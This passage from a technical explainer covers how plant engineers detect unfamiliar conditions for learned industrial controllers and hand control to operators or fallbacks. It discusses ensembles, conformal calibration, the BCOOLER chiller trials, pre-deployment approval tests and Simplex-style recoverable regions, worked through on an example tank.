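The best physical test of this approach among recent studies used a two-legged robot. In *RAPT*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulations of the robot moving normally, to reconstruct or predict its readings from recent ones. They then set thresholds using three one-minute runs of the real robot. The faults they tested included pushes, extra loads, motor failures and delayed signals.

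| Detector | Faulty runs caught, of 63 | False alarms, of 15 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| Three older detectors | 16 to 18 | 2 to 9 |
| RAPT | 54 | 1 |
| RAPT with range checks | 56 | 1 |

The most influential design choice was to use the largest deviation in any single reading instead of the average across all readings, because a fault often affects only a few of them. Fifteen normal runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate of more than a quarter of runs. The runs were also short, lasting ten minutes at most, whereas a plant runs for months.

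### Running the prediction backwards

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve on prediction residuals with an idea from physics. A large residual is ambiguous. The plant may have changed, or that step may simply be hard to predict, like the moment when a robot's foot hits the ground. They reasoned that such a step would be equally hard to predict in reverse. Their detector therefore works as follows:

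1. One network predicts the next state from the current state and the action.
2. Another network works backwards, estimating the current state from the next state and the action.
3. The detector subtracts one log-likelihood from the other, which should cancel any difficulty common to both directions.
4. It measures how far the result lies from its normal value at that point in a run, and averages this over the last 20 steps.

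One study compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander, three walking or running robots and a video game. The researchers trained ten separate controllers for each task and chose the severity of each fault before running any detector. Four kinds of fault suited all six tasks: noisy readings, missing readings, a sudden shift in readings, and a stuck actuator. Each detector was scored by the probability that it rated a step with a fault higher than a clean step, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

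The new detector had the best average score, at 0.958. The strongest established method based on prediction error scored 0.917, and Mahalanobis distance, the square root of T², scored 0.827. But the backward network contributed nothing measurable. A version with only the forward network did as well on the main score and slightly better on a related one, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Mittag and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from ordinary features (the correction for the stage of the run, the smoothing and the use of actions), and they recommend the forward-only version. Plant engineers can build this version from the predictive models that many of them already have.

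The improvement from including the controller's actions was also small, at 0.010. Mittag and colleagues attribute this to controllers that nearly always take the same action in the same state, so the action adds little information beyond the state. The same is true of many plant records.

Their most useful finding for a plant owner is that detector scores often drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so a tester who compares scores before and after a fault may mistake the drift for detection. When they labelled the later part of fault-free runs as faulty, eight of the 15 detectors, including their own, appeared to detect a fault. In an earlier study by the same team, one detector's test score dropped from 0.90 to 0.54 once they compared each faulty run with a clean run at the same point in the run.

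Some faults remained hard to detect. The lunar lander results include four that are close to problems in a plant:

| Fault | Mahalanobis distance | Error of one forward model | Mittag and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings scrambled in time | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| System responds more strongly than before | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Response drifts gradually | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

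Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance on three of the four, because the readings stayed plausible. The detectors that used predictions did better, but 0.7 is still a weak signal. Slow drift and late readings are common problems in a chemical plant.

### What detectors miss

Novelty is a poor measure of danger. In the nuclear test, most of the rejected predictions in the unfamiliar range were correct. A controller can also make a harmful decision in conditions that its training data covers well, if its model fits badly there. Hodge and colleagues treat the operating domain that engineers specify for a system as a separate boundary. Conditions can be inside that domain and still be missing from the training data. A flag may therefore mean that the plant has left its permitted range, which may call for a shutdown, or that the data collection was incomplete, which may call for more data.

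The plant can also change while the controller's inputs still look familiar. Hodge and colleagues call it concept shift when the inputs keep the same distribution but the right answer for them changes. Scale in the evaporator is an example, and no detector that examines only the controller's inputs can find it. A residual can reveal it, unless engineers keep updating the model. If they retrain it every day on the latest data, as the engineers at one cooling plant did, each day's scale becomes part of the model's baseline and the residual stays small. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a second copy of the model from when the tubes were clean and comparing against that as well. Bad records cause a similar problem. If the sensor stuck for a week during the two years of data and nobody removed that week, the detector will have learned that a level reading can stay constant while liquid accumulates.

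Engineers tend to tune a detector on the faults they can think of. If they tune it on sudden jumps in a reading, they may choose a threshold or averaging period that catches jumps but misses slow drift. Mittag and colleagues warn that publishing their set of faults lets later designers fit detectors to it, and they recommend testing on families of faults that those designers have not used. Tuning cannot help a detector recognise a hazard that none of the instruments measure, such as the toxic gas from the cleaning chemical.

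Unfamiliar conditions are also harder to detect when there are many readings. For n independent standardised readings, T² averages n under normal conditions. With two readings, a fault that moves one of them by five standard deviations raises the average score from 2 to 27, well above the 99% limit of 9.2. With 200 readings, the same fault raises the average from 200 to 225, which is below the limit of about 249, so the detector will usually miss it. Distances to stored data also become less informative. Among a million recorded points with two readings each, the nearest to a typical new point is a few thousandths of a standard deviation away. With 200 readings, the nearest is about 16 standard deviations away, compared with 20 for a point picked at random, so almost every new point looks far from the data.

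Real plant readings are strongly correlated, so 200 instruments may behave like 10 or 20 independent ones, which is why principal components help. Range checks, which set a separate limit on each reading, also help. In the example with 200 readings, limits of 4.1 standard deviations would keep false alarms to about 1% and would usually catch the fault that T² missed, so range checks are worth keeping even in a plant with better detectors.

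### How to test a detector in a particular plant

Published scores are a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a given plant, because the ranking of detectors changes with the fault and the system. The owner needs to test detectors on that plant's own data, against targets set in advance. Hodge and colleagues advise stating the targets as a rate of false alarms at a given rate of detection, since developers can't measure a requirement like "a robust detector". For the tank, the target might be to catch 90% of faults within ten minutes, with no more than one false alarm a month. Ten minutes is half the time an inflow of 16 takes to bring the level to its alarm.

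False alarms are the easier part to measure, because engineers can run the detector on the live plant without letting it switch anything and count its flags. By the 3/n rule, three months without a false alarm would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a month. The period should include a start-up, a change of season and some maintenance, when harmless novelty is most common.

Measuring how well a detector works requires examples of faults. Past incidents supply a few, and engineers can create others on a training simulator or by altering recorded data, such as by freezing the level reading or delaying it by five minutes. People who have not worked on the detector should choose the faults and their severity, and should hold back entire categories, such as all faults involving late readings. Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one, with the same feed and the same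 time since start-up. If the detector catches all of 30 independent faults, its miss rate on similar faults is probably below 10%. This result does not apply to kinds of fault that were not in the test.

The test should also record what the learned controller would have done in each case and whether that action would have caused harm in the simulator. Suppose the action is harmful in 5% of flagged cases and 0.1% of unflagged ones. If operators fail in 1% of such cases, the tank's owner should hand over when the chance of harm exceeds 1.2%. The owner should therefore hand over only the flagged cases, even though the controller's action would have been harmless in 95% of them. If the figures were 5% and 3%, the flag would be of little use, because handing over would be worthwhile with or without it.

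## Can a controller's own estimate of its uncertainty be trusted?

Besides running a separate novelty detector, engineers can train several versions of the controller's model, measure how far their predictions differ, and treat large differences as a warning. The differences tend to grow in conditions the training data didn't cover. But the versions can agree on a wrong answer, so engineers need to compare the predictions they agree on with real outcomes before relying on that agreement.

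### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

An ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the data in a different order. Where records are plentiful, they pull every network towards nearly the same answer. Where there are none, each network continues in its own direction. The controller takes the average as its prediction and the standard deviation, or spread, as its uncertainty. For the example tank's evaporator, five networks might predict these steam uses:

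| Inflow, m³/h | Five predictions, tonnes of steam an hour | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (familiar) | 2.19, 2.20, 2.20, 2.20, 2.21 | 2.20 | 0.006 |
| 16 (novel) | 2.9, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6, 3.9 | 3.40 | 0.34 |

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the alternatives and reports that ensembles are the standard against which researchers judge other methods. Methods that make random changes to one trained network need fewer computing resources, but they tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data because all the variants stay close to a single solution. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as one network, and adding more than five brings little further benefit.

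Uncertainty estimates can be unreliable at the edge of the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) tested several estimation methods on models of turbulent flow. Outside the training range, the ensemble's uncertainty followed the trend of the real errors better than most of the others, but it was over-confident at the border of the training data. A plant that drifts slowly out of the conditions its controller was trained on crosses that border first, so the controller may be over-confident just as conditions become unfamiliar.

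### Noise and missing data

Predictions can be uncertain because the process itself varies or because data is missing. Boiling is irregular, so the evaporator's steam use might vary by 0.1 tonnes an hour even when every reading stays the same. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more records would not reduce it. The uncertainty at an inflow of 16 is mostly epistemic, which means it comes from missing data, and a few weeks of running at 16 would remove most of it.

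An ensemble can estimate both if each network predicts a variance (the square of a standard deviation) as well as a value:

total variance = average of the networks' variances + variance of their predicted values

At an inflow of 10, the total is 0.1² + 0.006², or almost exactly 0.01, and nearly all of it is noise. At an inflow of 16, it is 0.1² + 0.34², or about 0.13, and more than 90% of it comes from disagreement between the networks.

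When a controller is uncertain because of random noise, a wider safety margin is more sensible than handing over the decision, since an operator cannot predict the fluctuations any better than the controller can. If it is uncertain because it lacks data, it has reason to wait, investigate or ask someone.

The two estimates are hard to keep apart. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that, in image models, they were so strongly correlated that they measured nearly the same thing. Gillis and Trappenberg add that the split depends on the model and its inputs. If engineers leave feed temperature out of the tank's model, the temperature's effect on steam use looks like noise. Once they include it, some of that uncertainty may turn out to come from a lack of records of cold feed.

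### How a cooling controller used its uncertainty

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how a learned controller, BCOOLER, used an ensemble on real equipment. DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane built BCOOLER to run chiller plants, which supply cold water for cooling large buildings. It replaced a set of fixed rules. Every five minutes it took in 50 readings and chose 12 action values, such as water temperatures, pump flows and the number of cooling towers in use. They designed it to use as little energy as possible while keeping the plant's sensor readings within 24 limits.

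Each decision had four steps:

1. The program generated about 100,000 candidate combinations of the 12 values, all of which satisfied 59 fixed rules about permitted actions.
2. Ten networks predicted the energy use of each candidate over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited reading would reach.
3. The program discarded every candidate that failed the test below for any of the 24 limits.
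4. It chose one of the remaining candidates, usually the one with the best energy score.

For an upper limit, the test was:

average prediction + α × spread ≤ limit

The engineers set α to 1. Suppose the chilled water must not get warmer than 7.0 °C, and for one candidate the ten networks predict peaks of 6.4, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 6.8, 6.8, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1 and 7.2 °C. The average is 6.8 °C, which is within the limit. Adding the spread of 0.24 °C gives a tested value of 7.04 °C, so the program discards the candidate. A second candidate has a higher average of 6.9 °C but a spread of only 0.05 °C. Its tested value is 6.95 °C, so the program keeps it.

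A higher α makes the controller more cautious. If real errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation equal to the spread, a candidate that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time with α at 1 and 2% with α at 2. But nothing guarantees that the errors are that size.

### Why the penalty changes sign

In 95% of its decisions, BCOOLER acted on what it had learned, choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use plus a penalty of α times the spread of its networks' predictions. Searching 100,000 candidates for the lowest prediction tends to find ones whose energy use the model underestimates, much as learning from logs overvalues untried actions. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes regions where a model is inaccurate as exploitable for this reason. The penalty makes such a candidate less attractive,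 but only if the networks disagree about it.

In the other 5%, BCOOLER explored. It subtracted the spread and picked at random from the remaining candidates, with better odds for those with low scores. Two invented candidates show the effect:

| Candidate | Predicted power, kW | Spread, kW | Score when exploiting | Score when exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 5 | 405 | 395 |
| B | 390 | 30 | 420 | 360 |

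The controller prefers A when it exploits and B when it explores. B might save a lot of energy or none, and trying it gives the networks data they lack. BCOOLER made about 14 exploratory choices a day, and their results went into the next day's retraining.

Exploring means deliberately leaving the experience base. It suited these buildings because the managers could accept small breaches of the limits, and every candidate had first passed the test with its margin. On the tank, where a bad choice could burn out the evaporator's tubes, engineers would have to confine exploration to setpoints well away from danger.

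BCOOLER had no separate threshold for novelty. It returned control to the old rules if no candidate passed the tests. Unfamiliar conditions could cause this by making the spread large for every candidate, but in the cases the engineers describe, the cause was contradictory limits. Control also went back automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, and both the developers and Trane could switch it off. Trane's staff then had to switch it on again by hand.

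### What the trials showed

The companies tested BCOOLER on a university campus and in a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Each trial lasted three months, between the warm and cool seasons. Control alternated daily between BCOOLER and the old rules. The analysts dropped the first two hours after each change of controller and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It stayed within the limits about as often as the old rules did, though both sometimes broke them. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment had little spare capacity.

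This is good evidence about energy, because the old rules ran in much the same weather and Trane had tuned them beforehand, but it is weaker evidence about the ensemble. The engineers did not have time to run BCOOLER with and without each of its features, so nobody knows how many poor actions the spread penalty prevented. They also did not report how well the spread matched the networks' actual errors.

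### Errors that the networks share

The engineers found that the early networks often ignored the plant's settings because the old rules had rarely varied them. An ensemble is poorly suited to detecting this serious fault. If all ten networks ignore a water temperature setpoint, they predict the same energy use at 6 °C as at 9 °C, with the same small spread, even if no record covers 9 °C.

The engineers dealt with this by writing unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a single behaviour. Each test took a recorded situation, changed one action and compared the predicted effect with what engineering knowledge and the records suggested. For example, at a cooling load of about 200 tons, running two chillers uses more energy than running one, but at 800 tons it uses less. The early networks' predictions did not change at all with the number of chillers. The engineers wrote tests for a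 few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to install a new model.

To pass the tests, BCOOLER's developers cut the inputs from 176 available readings to 50 and used different inputs for different predictions. They accepted larger errors on ordinary records so that the predictions would respond better to actions. The networks still got some relationships wrong, so the developers trained them only on data collected while BCOOLER was in control, even though the old rules had produced about ten times as much. They left the number of chillers to hand-written rules because a chiller that had switched on or off could not switch again for two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

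Sensor drift can cause another shared error. One chiller's temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit applied. BCOOLER learned to compensate by setting that chiller to 47 °F to get 45 °F water in the pipe, which saved energy. But technicians sometimes recalibrate sensors, and the paper shows that readings jumped suddenly when they did. Just after a recalibration, a setpoint of 47 °F would give water at about 47 °F. Ten networks trained on the old readings could all make the same mistake until new data corrected them.

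*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) shows that neural networks can agree with each other and still be wrong. Chavare trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes of a steel bumper beam and tested them on five more. If the spread of their predictions accurately measured error, the true displacement would fall within two standard deviations of the average prediction about 95% of the time. It did so 42% of the time. In two of the tests, nine of the networks agreed almost perfectly, yet the true displacement lay outside this band at about 95% of the time steps. In the other three, the band contained the true displacement around 66% of the time, but only because the tenth network had trained badly and its poor predictions widened the band.

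Randomly switching off parts of one network, which takes less computation, gave bands that contained the true value every time. The bands were nearly twice as wide on average as the ensemble's, and the predictions were less accurate. Five tests of one beam are too few to overturn the general preference for ensembles, but they show that an engineer has to measure how often the bands contain the true value in each application. The underlying problem, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains, is that an ensemble's spread involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs. A distance-based check does, so it can catch some of the cases in which the networks agree despite having no training data near the input.

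### Where to set the threshold

Engineers have to choose a threshold for the spread, above which the controller hands the decision to a person. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If 1% of ordinary decisions exceed the threshold, there are about three false hand-overs a day, or 86 in 30 days. Suppose one real novelty occurs in those 30 days and the detector has a 90% chance of catching it. On average, there will be 0.9 correct hand-overs and 86 false ones, so only about one hand-over in 100 will be correct.

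A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real events. The table assumes that the score follows a bell curve and that a real novelty moves it by 3.6 standard deviations, which gives the 90% detection rate in the first row.

| False alarms per ordinary decision | False hand-overs in 30 days | Chance of catching the real event | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 90% | 1% |
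| 0.1% | 8.6 | 70% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.9 | 46% | 35% |

The best row depends on how much harm a missed event does. Using the tank's figures, a hand-over costs $2,000 and the loss is $1,000,000 if harm occurs. Assume that an operator who is called always prevents it. The expected cost over 30 days is then:

| False alarms per ordinary decision | If a missed event has a 3% chance of harm | If it has a 30% chance of harm |
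|---|---|---|
| 1% | $178,000 | $205,000 |
| 0.1% | $28,000 | $109,000 |
| 0.01% | $19,000 | $166,000 |
| Never hand over | $30,000 | $300,000 |

If the chance of harm is 3%, the plant should choose the strictest threshold, even though it misses more than half of the real events. If the chance is 30%, the middle threshold is best. A 1% false-alarm rate is never the best choice here, and when the chance of harm is 3%, it costs nearly six times as much as having no detector.

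Engineers can also have the system raise an alarm only when the score stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive observations. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms in business processes, defines such a rule. If the tank's false flags were independent, three in a row would occur about once in nine years. But they probably aren't, since an unusually hot afternoon can affect a dozen readings in a row. If each false flag has an even chance of being followed by another, the plant gets a false hand-over about every three days, which is still far better than three a day.

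Requiring three readings at five-minute intervals delays the alarm until ten minutes after the first flag. With an inflow of 16 cubic metres an hour, the tank reaches its level alarm in 20 minutes, so the delay takes up half the time the operator has to respond. The rule would also miss a disturbance that lasts less than ten minutes.

A plant owner could use a simulator to help pick a detector, but should set its alarm threshold on the plant's own records. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real sodium facility. He altered both sets of data in the same ways to imitate cyber attacks, and compared the detectors at fixed false-alarm rates such as 0.1%. Detectors that did better on the simulator also tended to do better on the real data, but how often they raised alarms on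 the simulator did not predict how often they did so on the real data.

### Setting a threshold from the controller's failures

Setting the threshold by its false alarm rate limits how often the controller hands over unnecessarily. Engineers can instead start from the cases in which the controller does badly and set the threshold low enough to catch most of them. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, did this for a simulated local power network, where a learned controller set generators, batteries, capacitors and transformer taps. Each model in an ensemble predicted the range of results an action might produce. Zhang used the average width of these ranges to measure noise, and the differences between them to measure lack of data.

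He set the threshold as follows:

1. Run the controller in conditions held back from training, such as surges in demand and sudden losses of solar power.
2. Compare its results with those of a reference controller that performs optimally, and keep the states in which it does much worse. These are the critical states.
3. Calculate the lack-of-data score in each critical state.
4. Choose the threshold that the desired share of those scores will exceed.

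If there are 200 critical states and the owner will accept missing 10% of them, the threshold goes just above the 20th lowest score. During operation, when a score reaches the threshold, a conventional optimisation program takes over and calculates an action from the network's equations.

| Accepted share of critical states missed | Episodes with a fallback | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
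| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The constraint cost measures breaches of voltage and loading limits. Using the score was better than choosing episodes at random, since switching a random 76% of them to a perfect fallback would have removed only about 76% of the excess. But at the stricter setting, the learned controller ran without help in fewer than a quarter of the test episodes, which included conditions chosen to be difficult.

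Zhang also compared the ensemble with detectors based on density and distance. All of them distinguished unfamiliar episodes from ordinary ones about equally well, but only the ensemble's score was a useful guide to which unfamiliar episodes would go badly. Its rank correlation with the loss of performance was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 means no relationship. The other detectors' correlations were between −0.22 and −0.16. This is the best argument here for using the controller's own uncertainty, because most novel conditions are harmless and operators should spend their time on the harmful ones.

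The method would be difficult to use in a plant for two reasons. It needs a reference controller that outputs the best action, which a simulator can supply but a real plant usually can't. Zhang also had to calibrate each trained ensemble separately, because the size of the scores varied between ensembles. A plant that retrained its networks daily, as BCOOLER's engineers did, would also need to check its threshold daily.

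### What a calibration guarantee promises

For any model, conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range around each new prediction, with a guaranteed rate at which such ranges contain the true value. Suppose engineers hold back 99 hours of tank records and measure how far off the model's steam prediction was in each hour. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 90th, say 0.12 tonnes an hour. Their range for the next hour is the model's prediction plus or minus 0.12 tonnes an hour.

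If the new hour is just like the other 99, the band will contain the true value at least 90% of the time. This is because the new hour's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the errors are ranked by size, and in 90 of those places it is no larger than the 90th smallest stored error. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it holds even for a bad one, though the band may then be wide.

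The calculation assumes that the new hour is interchangeable with the stored ones, a property statisticians call exchangeability. Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that this is hard to verify and often fails in practice. If all 99 stored hours had inflows between 8 and 12, an hour with an inflow of 16 is not interchangeable with them. Its error could be ten times the largest stored error, and the calculation would still give a band of 0.12.

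Gillis and Trappenberg point out that even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all conditions. Suppose the band contains the actual value in 95% of routine hours but only 45% of start-up hours. If 90% of hours are routine and the rest are start-ups, the overall rate is 90%, but the band misses the actual value in 55% of start-up hours, which is when the operator needs it.

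Coverage can fall far below its target when the data change. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of chronic kidney disease, aimed for 90% coverage. Coverage was 97% on patients from the original source but only 22% to 25% on patients from another. Methods that adjust the band as results arrive can bring average coverage back up, but *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that under severe change they also made the predictions substantially less informative. For the tank, a band from 1 to 6 tonnes of steam an hour would nearly always contain the true value but would be too wide to help anyone choose a level.

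### Approving a controller before it runs

The same reasoning can apply to whole controllers. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a test that a trained controller must pass before a plant uses it. The owner specifies the mix of conditions the controller must handle, including sensor noise, delays and drift. A controller counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of them. The test approves the controller, rejects it or abstains. If the test abstains, the plant keeps a conventional controller.

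A search program runs about 150 simulations, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between success and failure. From the results, a neural network predicts the risk that the controller is unsafe. To find out how far to trust that prediction, the researchers apply it to 500 other controllers whose safety they have measured directly. Each safe controller gets a shortfall of 0, and each unsafe one gets 1 minus its predicted risk. The 451st smallest shortfall becomes the margin, and the rule is:

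approve if predicted risk + margin ≤ 0.05

An unsafe controller could pass only with a predicted risk of 0.05 or less, which would mean a shortfall of at least 0.95, far above the margin. A new controller has at most a 10% chance of a shortfall above the margin, so the chance that it is both unsafe and approved is at most 10%. The rule becomes useless if 50 or more of the 500 are unsafe controllers with predicted risks below 0.95, because the margin then exceeds 0.05 and nothing passes.

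The owner probably wants to know how likely an approved controller is to be unsafe, which the guarantee doesn't cover. If the procedure approves 20 of every 100 controllers and 10 of those 20 are unsafe, the guarantee still holds, even though an approved controller has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

The measured results were much better than that. In simulations of a paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of approved controllers failed, compared with 8.6% for a test based on an ensemble. The procedure reached a definite decision for 88.6% of controllers. But its performance depended on the owner's description of the conditions:

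| Conditions in use | Approved controllers that failed |
|---|---|
| As described | 4.4% |
| Shifted by 10% | 7.2% |
| Shifted by 30% | 19.4% |
| Shifted by 30%, with repeated recalibration | 9.2% |

When Jang and colleagues applied the procedure to a different process from the one it had learned on, the failure rate was 12% to 15%. They also say that biased selection breaks the guarantee. That could be a serious problem in practice, because a company that trains 50 controllers will submit the one that looks best in its simulator, not one picked at random. The researchers say the guarantees are relative to the simulator, and recommend running an approved controller in the background before it takes control.

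### What evidence would restore trust

Calibration measures how reliable a controller's uncertainty estimate is in conditions like those already recorded, but hand-overs matter most in unfamiliar conditions. Some tests can provide evidence about those. The test that hides tank records with inflows above 11 can check the ensemble's spread as well as its predictions. If the errors grow between 11 and 12 but the spread does not, the spread is no use as a hand-over signal on that plant. Unit tests like BCOOLER's can show whether the model responds sensibly to actions that rarely vary in the records.

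Once the controller is running, engineers can count how often the measured values fall inside its predicted bands. With a 15-minute horizon, they can check each prediction 15 minutes after it is made. Of 288 daily predictions with 90% bands, about 259 should be correct. A day with only 230 would be very unlikely by chance if the errors were independent, but errors at neighbouring times tend to be similar, so it may take several days to be sure. The kidney study recommends tracking the share of correct predictions, called coverage, as a sign that a model has left the conditions in which it is valid. The count can't give a warning before the first bad prediction, and it covers only the actions the controller has taken.

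To restore a guarantee, engineers need fresh calibration data from the new conditions. A 90% band needs at least nine cases. They would need 499 to bring the failure rate down to 0.2%, the tank's hand-over threshold with a perfect operator. The 3/n rule requires about 1,500 because it gives 95% confidence, while the conformal guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. At one independent case an hour, collecting 499 cases takes three weeks of running at an inflow of 16. During that time, something other than the learned controller's confidence has to keep the tank safe.

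## Is there always a safe state to fall back to?

Every rule for switching out a learned controller depends on having something safer to take over. Fallbacks range from leaving the valves where they are to shutting the plant down. None is safe in all conditions, and some processes cannot be stopped safely.

### Five fallbacks, from mild to drastic

| Fallback | On the tank | When it is dangerous |
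|---|---|---|
| Hold the last output | Leave the outlet valve at its present opening | The level is already rising or falling |
| Return to a fixed setpoint | Have the PID loop hold 2.0 metres | The outlet cannot pass enough liquid to hold that level |
| Switch to a fallback controller | Let a simpler program move both the feed valve and the outlet valve | The program relies on a failed sensor, or the level is already too high for it to recover |
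| Reduce load | Cut the feed to 8 cubic metres an hour | The upstream unit has nowhere to put the rest |
| Trip | Close the inlet valve | The evaporator keeps boiling, or the process has to keep running |

Holding the last output suits a steady plant and a short interruption, such as a few seconds of lost communication. But if inflow to the tank exceeds outflow by 2 cubic metres an hour, the level keeps rising while the outlet valve is frozen. Holding the last setpoint is safer because the PID loop can still move the valve, but that setpoint may be the bad decision that triggered the fallback. Using a setpoint that engineers chose in advance avoids this problem.

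A fixed setpoint helps only while the equipment can reach it. If 16 cubic metres an hour flow in and the outlet can pass only 10, the level rises 3 metres an hour even after the PID loop fully opens the outlet. Cutting the feed would stop the rise, but the upstream unit would then have to store the surplus or slow down. The steam flow would also have to be reduced with the feed, or the evaporator's tubes would dry out.

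A trip has similar side effects. If the safety instrumented system closes the inlet at 3.7 metres while the evaporator keeps drawing 10 cubic metres an hour, the tank runs empty in 44 minutes. The trip prevents an overflow, but the evaporator tubes then burn unless it also shuts off the steam.

Trying the mild options first takes time. If the plant holds a fixed setpoint for 15 minutes while the level rises at 3 metres an hour, the level goes from 2.0 to 2.75 metres, leaving 13 minutes before the interlock acts. So engineers must decide in advance when to give up on each option.

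### The Simplex architecture

In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a general design for choosing that moment. The design, now called the Simplex architecture, has two controllers. One performs well but is too complicated to verify. The other is simple, and engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe. A monitor lets the complicated controller run as long as the simple one could still take over safely, and switches to the simple one before that stops being true.

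Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains that it can be impossible to tell whether a complex controller's command is correct, but that the plant can safely carry it out if the resulting state is still within the stability margin. The monitor therefore only has to check the resulting state. If a learned controller on the tank chose a level of 1.7 metres for no good reason, the monitor would allow it, because the simple controller could bring the level back. This design doesn't depend on recognising novelty, and it lets a learned controller act in many unfamiliar conditions.

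An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to be another way of flying. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its normal flight control software is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older control laws can handle.

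The complicated controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists human pilots among the possible primary controllers. It also describes Auto GCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up.

### The recoverable region

The monitor has to identify the states from which the simple controller can still keep the plant safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. An admissible state is also recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, can keep the plant within those limits from then on. If a tank is just under its limit and filling too fast for any valve to close in time, its state is admissible but not recoverable.

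Suppose the tank's level must stay below 90% of its height, or 3.6 metres. The engineers assume that a severe surge could raise the level by 0.1 percentage points a second, and the simple controller's feed valve takes 60 seconds to act. The level can rise 6 points in that time, so the recoverable region ends at 84%. The level can also rise between one check by the monitor and the next, which gives:

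switching level = limit − fastest rise × (valve time + time between checks)

| Time between checks | Switching level | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 83.9% | 3.36 m |
| 1 minute | 78% | 3.12 m |
| 5 minutes | 54% | 2.16 m |
| 10 minutes | 24% | 0.96 m |

The tank normally runs between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. A monitor that checked every five minutes would sometimes switch out the learned controller during ordinary operation, and one that checked every ten minutes would never let it run. A cooling controller like BCOOLER can choose its settings every five minutes, but the monitor on a tank like this one has to check much more often, or the controller would have very little room to operate.

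The result is only as accurate as the figures in the formula. If the surplus flow falls steadily to zero while the valve closes, the level rises 3 points in that minute instead of 6, and the monitor could switch as late as 86.9%. If corrosion has slowed the valve so that it takes two minutes to close, the monitor should switch at 77.9%, and one still set to 83.9% would act too late. If the level sensor sticks, the scheme fails completely unless the monitor has its own sensor.

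Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues describe the same trade-off in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). If the safe region is too small, the system switches early and loses performance, but too large a region is unsafe. They did the slow calculations in advance for different operating conditions. The monitor then picked the region that applied at each moment and could also choose among several simple controllers. They tested the design in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, which followed a path under a learned controller. The monitor's check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control actions.

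The speed is encouraging, but the robot's safe region depended on only two errors, its distance from the path and its heading. A chemical plant can have hundreds of interacting variables, which makes its recoverable region much harder to calculate. Engineers may have to settle for a cautious region based on the few variables that matter most, such as level, pressure and temperature.

### Switching over without a jolt

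A change of controller can itself upset the plant. Suppose the learned controller has set the level setpoint to 1.9 metres and the tank has reached it. If the fallback changes the setpoint to 2.0 metres at once, the PID loop has an error of −0.1 metres. With Kp at 50 points per metre, the outlet valve immediately closes by 5 points and the evaporator loses part of its feed. Moving the setpoint over ten minutes avoids this. Engineers call a switch without a jump in outputs "bumpless transfer".

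The switch takes more care if the learned controller moves the valve directly while a PID loop stands by. The loop's integral term adds up past errors even when nothing uses the loop's output. Suppose the learned controller holds the level 0.1 metres above the idle loop's setpoint. With an integral gain (Ki) of 100 points per metre per hour, the idle loop adds 10 points to its calculated valve opening every hour. Within five hours that calculated opening reaches its maximum, and the loop would suddenly open the valve all the way if it took over.

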